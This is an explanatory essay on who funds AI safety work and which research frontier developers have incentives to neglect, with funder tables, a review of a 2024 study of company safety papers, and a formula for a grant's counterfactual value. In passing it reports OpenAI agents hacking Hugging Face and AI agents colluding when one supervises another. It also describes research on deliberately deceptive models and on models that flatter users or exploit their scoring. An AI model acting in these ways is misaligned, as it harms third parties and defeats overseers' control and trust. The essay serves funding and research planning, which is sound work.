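# Funding AI safety work that frontier developers have incentives to neglect

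## Who pays for AI safety work, and why outside money might go where developers' money does not

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Much of it happens inside the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rest depends on external funders, meaning foundations, individual donors, pooled funds that combine several donors' money, and government bodies. External funders have far more to spend in 2026 than in 2024, so it now matters more whether they fund work that developers would have paid for anyway.

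Developers' spending on in-house safety work is hard to estimate. The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that AI companies invest substantial resources in making models safe. But the forum essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes their safety budgets as small in a footnote, and neither source gives a figure. The kinds of work are clearer. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grantmaker, listed areas that suit developers' strengths: scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output people struggle to check), tests for dangerous capabilities, and some forms of interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model).

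### External funders and their totals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the dominant external funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and helping organisations start) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

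Manifund, a platform where projects publicly request grants, keeps a running list of the other funders. The table gives the sums in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
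| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money of more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
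| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funders together | Training body, foundation programme, platform, small fund | about $7M | about $33M |

Several of these figures are uncertain. Manifund added up two public grant lists to get its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving, which is why that total exceeds the $351 million that the foundation reports for technical safety, security and field-building. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers its other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. Some money is counted twice because one funder passes it on to another. With those caveats, the rows add up to roughly $570 million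 for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Grantees often draw on several of these sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's backers.

These sums put an often-repeated comparison out of date. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. If climate giving has stayed at that level and the expected 2026 sums arrive in full, the ratio falls to between five and eight. Coefficient Giving's billion alone would bring it down to between nine and fifteen. Both ratios are rough and compare giving in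 different years.

More money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, so much of the new money would come from people with stakes in the companies that safety work is supposed to check. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Up to the summer of 2026, the growth came mostly from long-standing funders; according to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), new donors had not yet brought in much. A shortage of people to vet projects may limit funding more than a shortage of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring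 appeal for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to place tens of billions of dollars over several years but have too few advisers. Recruiters have reason to stress a shortage of staff, but Coefficient Giving reports the same limit on its own growth.

Governments, by contrast, mainly pay for testing capacity. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models before release, and the EU AI Office enforces the EU's rules on frontier models. Governments also fund research. The UK institute created the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for outside alignment researchers, and AI Forge, a joint programme of the American agencies DARPA and NSF, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. These sums are for single programmes and exclude the agencies' running costs.

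Philanthropy also supports the public bodies that test AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes these bodies as small teams that have to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to fulfil their basic mandates. Founders Pledge, a charity that runs a pooled fund for catastrophic risks, therefore put $700,000 of the roughly $1.2 million it granted in that half-year into two groups that were building tests of AI manipulation for the EU AI Office. Outside funders will thus find gaps left by governments as well as by developers.

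### What developers pay outsiders to do

Developers also pay for safety work by people outside their own staff. One example is the *AI Safety Fund*, started in October 2023 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund holds a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists such as Tallinn, and has paid out two rounds of grants. Manifund thinks it is now winding down, since the Forum has announced no grantees in 2026 and plans to spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects.

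The fund is small, but it is evidence that developers sometimes pay for unflattering research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, it supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to find out whether a frontier model could help a malicious person do dangerous laboratory work. A high score on the test is bad news for the model's developer.

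Individual developers also have their own schemes. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026), and in April 2026 it launched a fellowship for outside safety researchers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) places the fellowship in a wider trend. It reports that Anthropic's fellows receive money, mentorship and computing resources and typically publish their results, that Google places students on its research teams, and that Microsoft and Meta have expanded their academic grants. Thinking Machines Lab, a younger developer, offers support in kind, with up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service for people who study the safety of models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

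The OpenAI Foundation could provide far more money than all of these sources. It falls between the categories because it is a grantmaking nonprofit whose wealth is a stake in a developer. Zaremba, who heads its "AI resilience" programme, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and said that society needs, among other things, independent institutions to evaluate model safety. OpenAI has also said that the Foundation will support independent testing. According to Manifund, the Foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November 2026. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the money will pay for hard tests of OpenAI's own products.

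Developers do fund safety work, including some done by outsiders. Their funding schemes repeatedly cover alignment, interpretability, security and the measurement of dangerous capabilities. They do not include inquiries into the sponsor's own board or legal help for its dissenting employees. A subject's absence from an announcement is weak evidence that a developer would refuse to fund it, but few companies would be likely to pay for either of these.

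### The case for filling gaps

Gap-filling means choosing grants mainly because developers are unlikely to pay for the work. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund gives four reasons for money that does not come from developers:

- Developers answer to investors. They have reason to prefer safety measures that also improve their finances, and they may play down serious risks in order to sell products.
- Developers have great influence over the public conversation about AI risk, and researchers outside them may find it easier to dissent or to point out irresponsible conduct.
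- Developers favour methods that suit large models and large budgets, and they neglect areas such as alignment theory or the close study of small models.
- Developers hire and fund established researchers, and do less to train newcomers.

Some of these reasons have held up better than others. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's statement is undated but describes the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 fund as recent news, and fellowships at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since weakened its point about newcomers. Its point about methods could weaken too, since the Fund itself says that developers have adopted some of the methods that nonprofits and academics explored first. The arguments about incentives and dissent are more durable because they depend on what a company is, not on what it funds in a given year. All of these arguments come from the Fund's case for its own existence.

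*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* explains the rationale in terms of marginal returns. Safety work protects a developer's brand and heads off lawsuits and regulation, so the developer will fund it until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. An outside grant for work short of that point changes roughly nothing, because the developer would have funded the work anyway. Outside money is needed for safety work beyond that point.

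The range of safety work that developers will fund also changes over time. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the essay, the commercial reward for safety has risen sharply since then. If so, developers may now fund, unprompted, some projects that only a charity would have funded in 2025.

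This deliberately simple model assumes that developers spend on safety for commercial reasons, though the essay acknowledges that some may spend more than those reasons require. The essay also acknowledges that ignoring this effect has probably wasted little money so far, because the commercial reward for the most important safety work was low until recently. But the model raises a concern about the totals above, because outside money does not necessarily go where developers' money is missing. Some of the largest recent grants, such as the $160 million for Resolution, pay for alignment research, a field in which developers are active too. Such a grant may be excellent, but its justification has to be that the work is better, more open or further from commercial use than what developers would produce.

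Developers may underfund safety work for two reasons. Public-good neglect occurs when the work does the developer no harm but others share the benefit. Coefficient Giving's example is public data on computing power and trends in AI models, which it says often carry little commercial incentive. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles such data with Coefficient Giving's support. Everyone who plans around AI can use the figures, but no single developer gains enough from them to pay for them. Conflict-driven neglect occurs when the work could lose the developer money, damage its reputation or limit its freedom of action. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a grantee of the Berlin-based Global Technology Risk Foundation, is an example. If a developer funded the initiative and an employee came forward with evidence of a hidden danger, the developer might face an investigation or a delayed product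 as a result of work it had paid for.

The two kinds of neglect need different remedies. Developers can fix some neglect of public goods by sharing the cost, which is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum's fund was for, but sharing the cost of work they do not want done will not make them want it. The two kinds can overlap. Epoch AI's figures are a public good, but they could also embarrass a developer whose claims they contradict.

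Developers' conflicts of interest seem most likely to lead them to neglect four kinds of work. In independent evaluation, a body that the developer does not control tests the developer's models, safeguards or safety claims. Scrutiny of company governance examines who can overrule a developer's executives and whether the company keeps its public commitments. Astralis, which has about $100 million to place in 2026, is still scoping work on company oversight. Whistleblower support gives legal and practical help to employees who report dangers or misconduct. Research critical of scaling questions whether building ever larger and more capable models is beneficial, safe or necessary, or studies how to slow or replace that approach.

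The main alternative to gap-filling is hits-based giving, in which a funder picks grants that have a small chance of producing a very large benefit. The funder expects most grants to achieve little and judges the portfolio by its few great successes.

A grant may meet both tests or only one. A modest grant to keep a testing group open may fill a clear gap with no prospect of transforming anything, while an ambitious alignment project could bring enormous benefits in a field where developers already spend heavily. A developer's refusal to fund work also doesn't show whether the work is good, because companies turn down bad ideas too. An external funder has to decide whether the likely absence of developers' money should be the main reason for a grant or one consideration among several.

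## Predicting which work developers will leave unfunded

A funder can estimate whether developers will pay for a project by asking four questions about it, in this order:

1. Would the result help the developer sell or improve its product?
2. Could the result create legal, regulatory or reputational costs for the developer?
3. Would the result lose its value if the developer paid for it?
4. Has the developer already published work of this kind, or hired people to do it?

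Developers will probably pay for safety work that would improve their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful, so its routine use doesn't need charitable funding.

If a safety result has little commercial use, a developer may neglect the work because most of the benefit would go to others, or because the result could hurt its own business. A funder can judge which reason to expect from how much the result is likely to hurt the developer. Law and reputation can also push a developer towards safety work, so the funder has to judge the net effect. For example, a rule that requires safety tests gives developers a reason to invent them, even though their models may then fail.

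Some work is worth funding from outside even though it is useful to the developer. For example, a company has commercial reasons to pay for a test that shows its model is safe, but regulators and customers have less reason to trust a tester who depends on the company.

The last step is to check the reasoning against the developer's record. A published paper, a research team or a grant programme is better evidence than a guess about incentives. But this record can't show that a need has been met when the work must be independent, because no number of in-house evaluations can replace an outside one.

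### What three developers published up to mid-2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) applied similar reasoning to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Writing for the think tank IAPS, they wanted to help outside funders avoid duplicating the companies' work. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They left out work on preventing model theft, fixing systems after release and strengthening society's defences.

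A paper qualified if a company had published it on its website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The researchers went through the websites by hand and searched a preprint server for titles with certain keywords. They found 80 papers and sorted each into the single best-fitting of nine categories. An earlier version had only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded relevant ones; the corrected study dates from 25 September 2024. The researchers added two categories, multi-agent safety and control, that academics and nonprofits were exploring but for which they found no company papers.

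Because companies do not publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also assessed three incentives for each category: whether the work makes products more useful, how it affects the company's reputation, and how it relates to regulation. The table summarizes their judgments.

| Approach | Papers | Usefulness | Reputation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better use of people's judgments in training | 31 | Large | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer unlawful answers |
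| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model reasons from its internals | 19 | Indirect, possibly large | Weak with customers, good for hiring | Could ease compliance or invite new rules |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses | Fewer public failures | Some sectors may demand it |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Some lessons for building better models | Supports safety claims, unless the model fails | Governments increasingly require tests |
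| Power-seeking tendencies: measuring and curbing a model's pursuit of resources or influence | 3 | Could limit what products do | Small for now | Hard to write rules for |
| Honest AI: accurate reports of a model's beliefs and reasoning | 3 | Large | Builds trust | Strict rules unlikely soon |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | None soon | Little public attention | Too early to mandate |
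| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only through wider deployment | Prevents some damaging leaks | Helps with privacy and safety rules |
| Model organisms of misalignment: simple systems with deliberate flaws | 1 | Small | Could alarm the public | Could invite rules and liability |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Grows as companies deploy agents | Blame is hard to assign | Responsibility is hard to assign |
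| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Only through wider deployment | Mostly among experts | No relevant rules known |

Four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, and incentives explain part of that pattern. Work on human feedback quickly leads to better products. Methods that curb power-seeking could make an AI agent worse at planning and persistence, which a customer would want in a system that manages a supply chain.

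Research on model organisms is the study's clearest case of work neglected because it conflicts with a developer's interests. The term comes from biology, where researchers use mice when experiments on people would be too difficult or risky. AI researchers build a simple model with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to test whether safety techniques remove it. A company that does this may frighten the public and give regulators evidence for stricter rules. The work also creates a record that the company knew about a danger, which could count against it in a negligence case.

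Incentives poorly predict the number of papers on two other approaches. Honest AI would make products more reliable, yet it had only three papers. Interpretability had 19, although its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this interest may come more from Anthropic's values and history than from general corporate incentives, since Anthropic wrote 12 of "the 17 papers" in the category. (The figure of 17 seems to predate the correction.) They left company values out of their analysis because it was unclear how values would shape research priorities and because companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rise. That seems reasonable for a forecast, but a funder who also leaves out values will sometimes predict neglect of work that a company does because it cares about the subject.

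The categories are also broad enough to hide gaps. Human feedback was the most crowded category, but it includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Debate was still speculative in 2024, and the researchers expected companies to concentrate on methods with quicker and more certain returns. Funders should therefore apply the four questions to individual projects rather than whole fields.

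### The predictions

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would stay neglected without outside help. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honest AI, power-seeking and unlearning. They mostly saw no reason for the four large categories to shrink.

A reader of Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, a LessWrong post sharing the study, asked why control was missing from the list of likely gaps, since companies had published nothing on it and had few incentives to start. The researchers left it out because they found nothing in control work that conflicts with a company's interests, so companies might adopt it once outsiders showed that it worked. An outside grant for control could therefore be useful for a few years as a demonstration.

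The reader also doubted that model organisms would necessarily lead to more regulation. If researchers struggled to produce misaligned models, that would suggest alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for strict rules. This is a fair point, but a company has to start the research before it knows the result.

The study did not claim to identify good grants, and it did not consider whether an approach is promising, whether it could do harm, or who is best placed to pursue it. Delaney and Guest, who co-wrote the study, later drew a bolder conclusion in the title of their article *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, which calls on governments and philanthropists to fill those gaps.

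### How the predictions have fared

The prediction about multi-agent safety has failed for at least one of the three companies. The field deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact. They may fail to cooperate, or they may collude when one is supposed to supervise the other. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), who all work at Google DeepMind, argue that human-level general AI might first appear as a group of cooperating agents, none of which has that ability alone. They propose confining such agents to simulated economies with market rules, audits and reputation systems, but they do not test the proposal experimentally.

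In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a fund of up to $10 million for outside research, with Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, as partners and support from Google.org. It invited proposals on realistic test environments, the behaviour of networks of agents, the protocols agents use to identify and trust one another, and methods for monitoring them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, applicants could seek up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier. The announcements do not break the total down by partner, so Google's contribution could be modest.

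Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built more agents, but they thought unclear blame for failures might still discourage companies from working on it. At Google DeepMind, the growing use of agents seems to have mattered more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that most groups of agents still have a single operator, but agents belonging to different parties are starting to meet on shared digital infrastructure. A company that sells agents has a direct interest in how those interactions go. The funding call came a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so that incident can't have prompted it. None of this shows that Anthropic or OpenAI made a similar move.

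The prediction that developers will leave work on model organisms unfunded looks doubtful. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* among OpenAI's publications. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers now use models with this trait as model organisms. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses them alongside models that flatter their users or exploit flaws in how they are scored.

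The OpenAI paper is some evidence against the forecast, though one paper is not a research programme. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the method, might continue against its incentives, but they made no such exception for OpenAI.

Outsiders can do this research at low cost, which also weakens the case for treating it as a large gap. The consistency-training experiments adapted existing models by training a small set of added weights. For models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 1,000 examples were enough to produce a model that exploits its scoring, and about 20 were enough to produce one that flatters users. Because of computing costs, the researchers trained only one version of each 70-billion-parameter model, compared with five of each smaller model.

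Grants may now do more good by improving model organisms than by adding more of them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from these models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training method. Replicating results with different training methods would show which ones hold up, but developers have little reason to fund such unglamorous work.

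The prediction that has held up best is that developers would neglect safety by design. Current AI relies on deep learning, which produces systems too complicated for anyone to prove safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that most alternatives either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that depart from the way companies train leading models. Its example is Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals of their own. A developer whose business depends on agents would have to give up much of its product to adopt that design fully. It might have more use for a Scientist AI as a guardrail on its agents, which the proposal also allows.

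Developers also have reason to neglect some designs because they make models less capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes turning what a model has learned into computer code that researchers can formally verify. This only works for knowledge that someone can write down. A physicist could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the process by which she recognises her own mother. The code would lack anything the model had learned that no one can write down.

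The 2025 *Shallow review* lists little work in this area from anyone: five outputs on AI with formal safety guarantees, two on Scientist AI and ten on agent foundations, the mathematical study of concepts such as agency and optimisation. It lists 44 on sparse coding, a single branch of interpretability. These counts cover the whole field, so the three companies produced at most 17 of the listed outputs on the first three topics. The counts are rough, because the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and a commenter reported that one section contained invented titles.

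Even within safety by design, the boundary between work developers will fund and work they will neglect is moving. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software behaves as specified, used to require scarce experts and a lot of labour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make it practical on a large scale, for example to guarantee that an agent stays within approved systems. Developers have an obvious use for formal verification, since it can help protect their own infrastructure. They have much less use for research into replacements for deep learning, though Delaney and colleagues place both under safety by design.

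There are also signs of the growth that the study predicted. The same survey lists 22 outputs on control and 18 on unlearning across the field in 2025, and OpenAI published a paper on monitoring its models' written reasoning, a technique that the 2024 study treated as part of honest AI. Repeating the study's count with the same method would test the forecast better than these examples do. On present evidence, Delaney and colleagues erred only in overestimating how long developers would neglect certain subjects. A funder who relied on the 2024 list in 2026 might therefore have paid for work that companies had begun to support.

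### Research on products already in use

The Delaney study excluded the monitoring and repair of systems after release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined the whole life of a product in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. Company authors contributed to 383 and university authors to 795.

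Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, after adjusting for each institution's share of a paper's authors. But companies increasingly concentrated their safety research on alignment and model testing, most of which happens before release, and gave less attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias. Early OpenAI papers, for example, had dealt with the misuse of models after release. This shift matters beyond the companies because their safety papers get far more citations than those from universities.

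The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to high-risk uses and commercial harms. The table shows some of the results, again adjusted for authorship.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
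| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but about six times as many on medical uses and misinformation. The two groups published nearly the same number on accuracy, as we would expect from the usefulness question, since a chatbot that makes fewer errors is easier to sell. None of the papers on behavioural effects dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

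Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and, more controversially, an "ideology" of concern about human extinction that directs attention to what a model might do in future. The commercial explanation is plausible because records of how people use a product can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and a company that publishes them may supply evidence for a lawsuit against it.

But commercial incentives don't fully explain which subjects are neglected. The high-risk subjects together made up 4% of company papers and only 6% of university papers, although universities don't sell chatbots. Lack of data probably holds academics back, since companies have the conversation logs and incident reports and control who else sees them. A grant for research on deployed products may therefore achieve little unless the grantee has another source of data.

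The study used crude search terms, and its findings support a policy its authors favour, giving outside researchers access to usage data. These are reasons not to read much into small differences, such as the gap between 4% and 6%, but they do not undermine the broad contrast between accuracy and misinformation.

### What paper counts miss

A company may do safety research without publishing it, so a drop in publications can mean less research or more secrecy. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing results that also improve a product could help competitors, and that publishing work on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to succeed. They think robustness research is particularly likely to stay private. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that the company may be holding papers back to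 protect its competitive position.

Counts of papers leave out some published safety work. According to the *Shallow review*, OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers.

The sharpest criticism of the 2024 count came from Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. Conmy estimated that the dataset missed about half of his team's interpretability research from the period, and he pointed to two papers wrongly labelled as interpretability. Oscar Delaney replied that a language model had assigned the labels in a first pass, and that the researchers had since moved both papers to other categories. He conceded the omissions, explaining that neither the keyword search nor the company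 website had led to the missing papers. He declined to add them afterwards because that would have treated the companies inconsistently.

The exchange also showed that Delaney and colleagues had counted Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called them papers, but had excluded Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable. Delaney preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper. That choice is defensible, but it inflates Anthropic's apparent lead in interpretability.

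For a funder, missing papers matter most where the count is close to zero. A few more papers on interpretability would not change the view that companies take it seriously. In multi-agent safety, the same search rules missed relevant work entirely. The study mentions Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, and a team there devoted to game theory and multi-agent research. The papers were not counted because their titles lacked the right keywords, or for similar technical reasons, so a funder who checked only the table would have seen no work in the area.

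Stein-Perlman himself called counting papers "crude" because it ignores how good they are. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought that research outside the companies had probably produced more safety progress in total, a claim that counting company papers can't test. When checking a developer's record, a funder should also look at system cards, team pages, job advertisements and funding calls, and talk to people in the field. The funder should do this shortly before deciding on the grant, since the forecast for multi-agent safety proved wrong within two years.

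### Five grants put through the test

The next table applies the four questions to five imaginary proposals as they would look in late 2026.

| Proposal | Helps the product? | Could cost the developer? | Loses value if the developer pays? | Developers' record | Likely need for outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated marketplace for testing groups of AI agents | Yes | Little, since blame is hard to assign | Mostly no | Google DeepMind publishes on it and co-sponsors a fund | Low |
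| Replications of experiments on deliberately deceptive models | A little | Yes, if they reveal a weakness in its safety methods | Partly | Some published work on model organisms | Moderate |
| An alternative to deep learning with formal safety guarantees | Not soon | Little | No | Very few papers | High, after checking government funding |
| A test of whether a developer's safety claims are true | Yes, if the model passes | Yes, if it fails | Yes | Plenty of in-house testing | High |
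| A study of emotional dependence on chatbots | No, if it leads people to use them less | Yes | Yes | No papers on the subject up to March 2025 | High, if the researchers can get data |

Google DeepMind's call for proposals names virtual marketplaces as an example of what it wants to support, so the marketplace proposal is not neglected. A funder who took the zero in the 2024 count at face value would mistakenly rank it near the top. Outside money might still be worthwhile for a part that the sponsors would rather avoid, such as comparing how badly different companies' agents behave, but that would be a different proposal and would need its own assessment.

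Tests of safety claims may need outside funding even though companies already work on them. Companies published nine papers on evaluations in the period that Delaney and colleagues studied, and regulation gives them reasons to do more. But a company benefits from tests that its models can pass, and paying an outside tester does not fully solve this problem if lenient testers win more contracts. Delaney and colleagues therefore make an exception for evaluations, which they think governments and philanthropists may have reason to support however much companies spend. Some evaluators try to protect themselves from this pressure with rules about whose money they accept.

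Developers neglect the alternative to deep learning because it is a public good. The work would embarrass no one, but it would not produce anything to sell soon. The four questions can mislead here because they cover only developers, and Delaney and colleagues note that ARIA had already put £59 million into a programme on AI with formal guarantees. They also report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading proponent of agent foundations, had moved away from that work because it doubted that results would come in time. Developers may share that doubt.

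The study of emotional dependence is the strongest case of conflict-driven neglect in the table. Its findings could support lawsuits such as those that Strauss and colleagues describe against Character.ai, a chatbot company whose bots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. A company that earns more when people return to its chatbot also has little reason to look for signs that they return too often. Because the company owns the conversation logs, the funder should ask for a realistic plan to obtain data, perhaps from volunteers who share their own conversations, before committing the full grant.

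## Estimating what a grant adds

A funder who has judged how likely developers are to pay for a project can turn that judgement into a rough estimate of counterfactual value, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. The estimate needs four numbers:

- V, the value of the work if someone does it now
- p, the probability that a developer would do it anyway
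- d, the delay before the developer did it
- T, the time over which the value of the work falls evenly to zero

There is a probability of 1 − p that nobody would do the work without the grant, and in that case the grant adds the whole of V. If a developer would have done it after a delay of d, its version would have been worth V(1 − d/T) by then. The grant then adds only what the delay would have cost, V·d/T. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the value that the grant adds:

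V(1 − p) + V·p·d/T

The formula holds if d is at most T. If the developer would take longer than T, its version would be worthless by the time it arrived, so the grant adds V.

Two hypothetical projects cost the same, and all the numbers here are illustrative. One is a tool for monitoring AI agents, worth 100, which a developer would build without the grant with a probability of 0.7. The other is an audit of whether a developer has kept its safety promises, worth 50, which would happen without the grant with a probability of 0.05. In both cases, the work would arrive 6 months later without the grant, and it loses its value over 36 months. A grant for the tool adds 30 because the developer might never build it and about 12 because the tool arrives sooner, for a total of about 42. A grant for the audit adds about 48, so the audit is the better choice even though it is worth half as much.

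The ranking depends heavily on p, as the table shows for the tool. The audit's figure stays at 48 throughout.

| Probability that a developer builds the tool anyway | What a grant for the tool adds | Better grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75 | Tool |
| 0.5 | 58 | Tool |
| 0.625 | 48 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 42 | Audit |
| 0.9 | 25 | Audit |

Few funders can tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.7, so they shouldn't choose a grant based on a lead of 48 to 42. With p back at 0.7, the tool also ranks first if the delay is ten months instead of six, or if the work loses its value over 20 months instead of 36. A funder should try a high and a low value for each number and see whether the ranking changes.

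Multi-agent safety gives some idea of a realistic delay. Delaney and colleagues counted no company papers on it up to July 2024, and Google DeepMind announced its joint fund 23 months later. If such work loses its value over 36 months, a grant made in July 2024 would have kept nearly two thirds of its value even if the fund had been certain to follow. The true delay was shorter, because Google DeepMind already had researchers in the field whom the count missed. Still, a grant can be worth making even when developers will eventually do the work.

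### When other funders pull back

The formula covers only developers, but a grant can also lead other external funders to spend less on the same work. Let A be the formula's result, and let s be the amount those funders withdraw, as a share of the grant. They will spend that money on something else, where a grant of the same size would add B. If the value of the work is proportional to the money spent on it, the grant adds (1 − s)A + sB.

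Suppose other funders withdraw a quarter of the money from the audit and waste it. The audit grant then adds 36 instead of 48 and falls behind the monitoring tool. If they instead move the money to projects where a grant of this size adds 30, the total is 43 and the audit stays just ahead. Displacement is therefore a serious loss only when the displaced money goes to much less valuable work.

Medical research offers a measurement of s. In *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good*, Kyle, Ridley and Zhang (2018) studied how 398 government agencies and nonprofits in 41 countries funded research on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases between 2007 and 2014. The US government supplied 59% of the money, close to Coefficient Giving's share of outside AI safety funding in 2026. Diseases that are urgent or promising to study attract money from all funders at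 once, so simply comparing funders' spending would be misleading. They therefore looked at changes in US funding that followed changes in the membership of congressional appropriations committees, which should not directly affect what other countries spend.

When American funding for a disease rose by 10%, other funders cut theirs by 2–3% the following year. An extra American dollar thus raised total spending by about 70 to 80 cents, which puts s between 0.2 and 0.3. The other funders rarely abandoned a disease altogether. Kyle and colleagues could not tell whether these funders were free riding or sensibly moving money to other diseases, so the study doesn't help estimate B. AI safety funders know a good deal about one another's grants, so they could respond more strongly than governments did. A funder can find this out more easily than an economist can, by asking the others what they plan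 to do.

### What outside research does to company research

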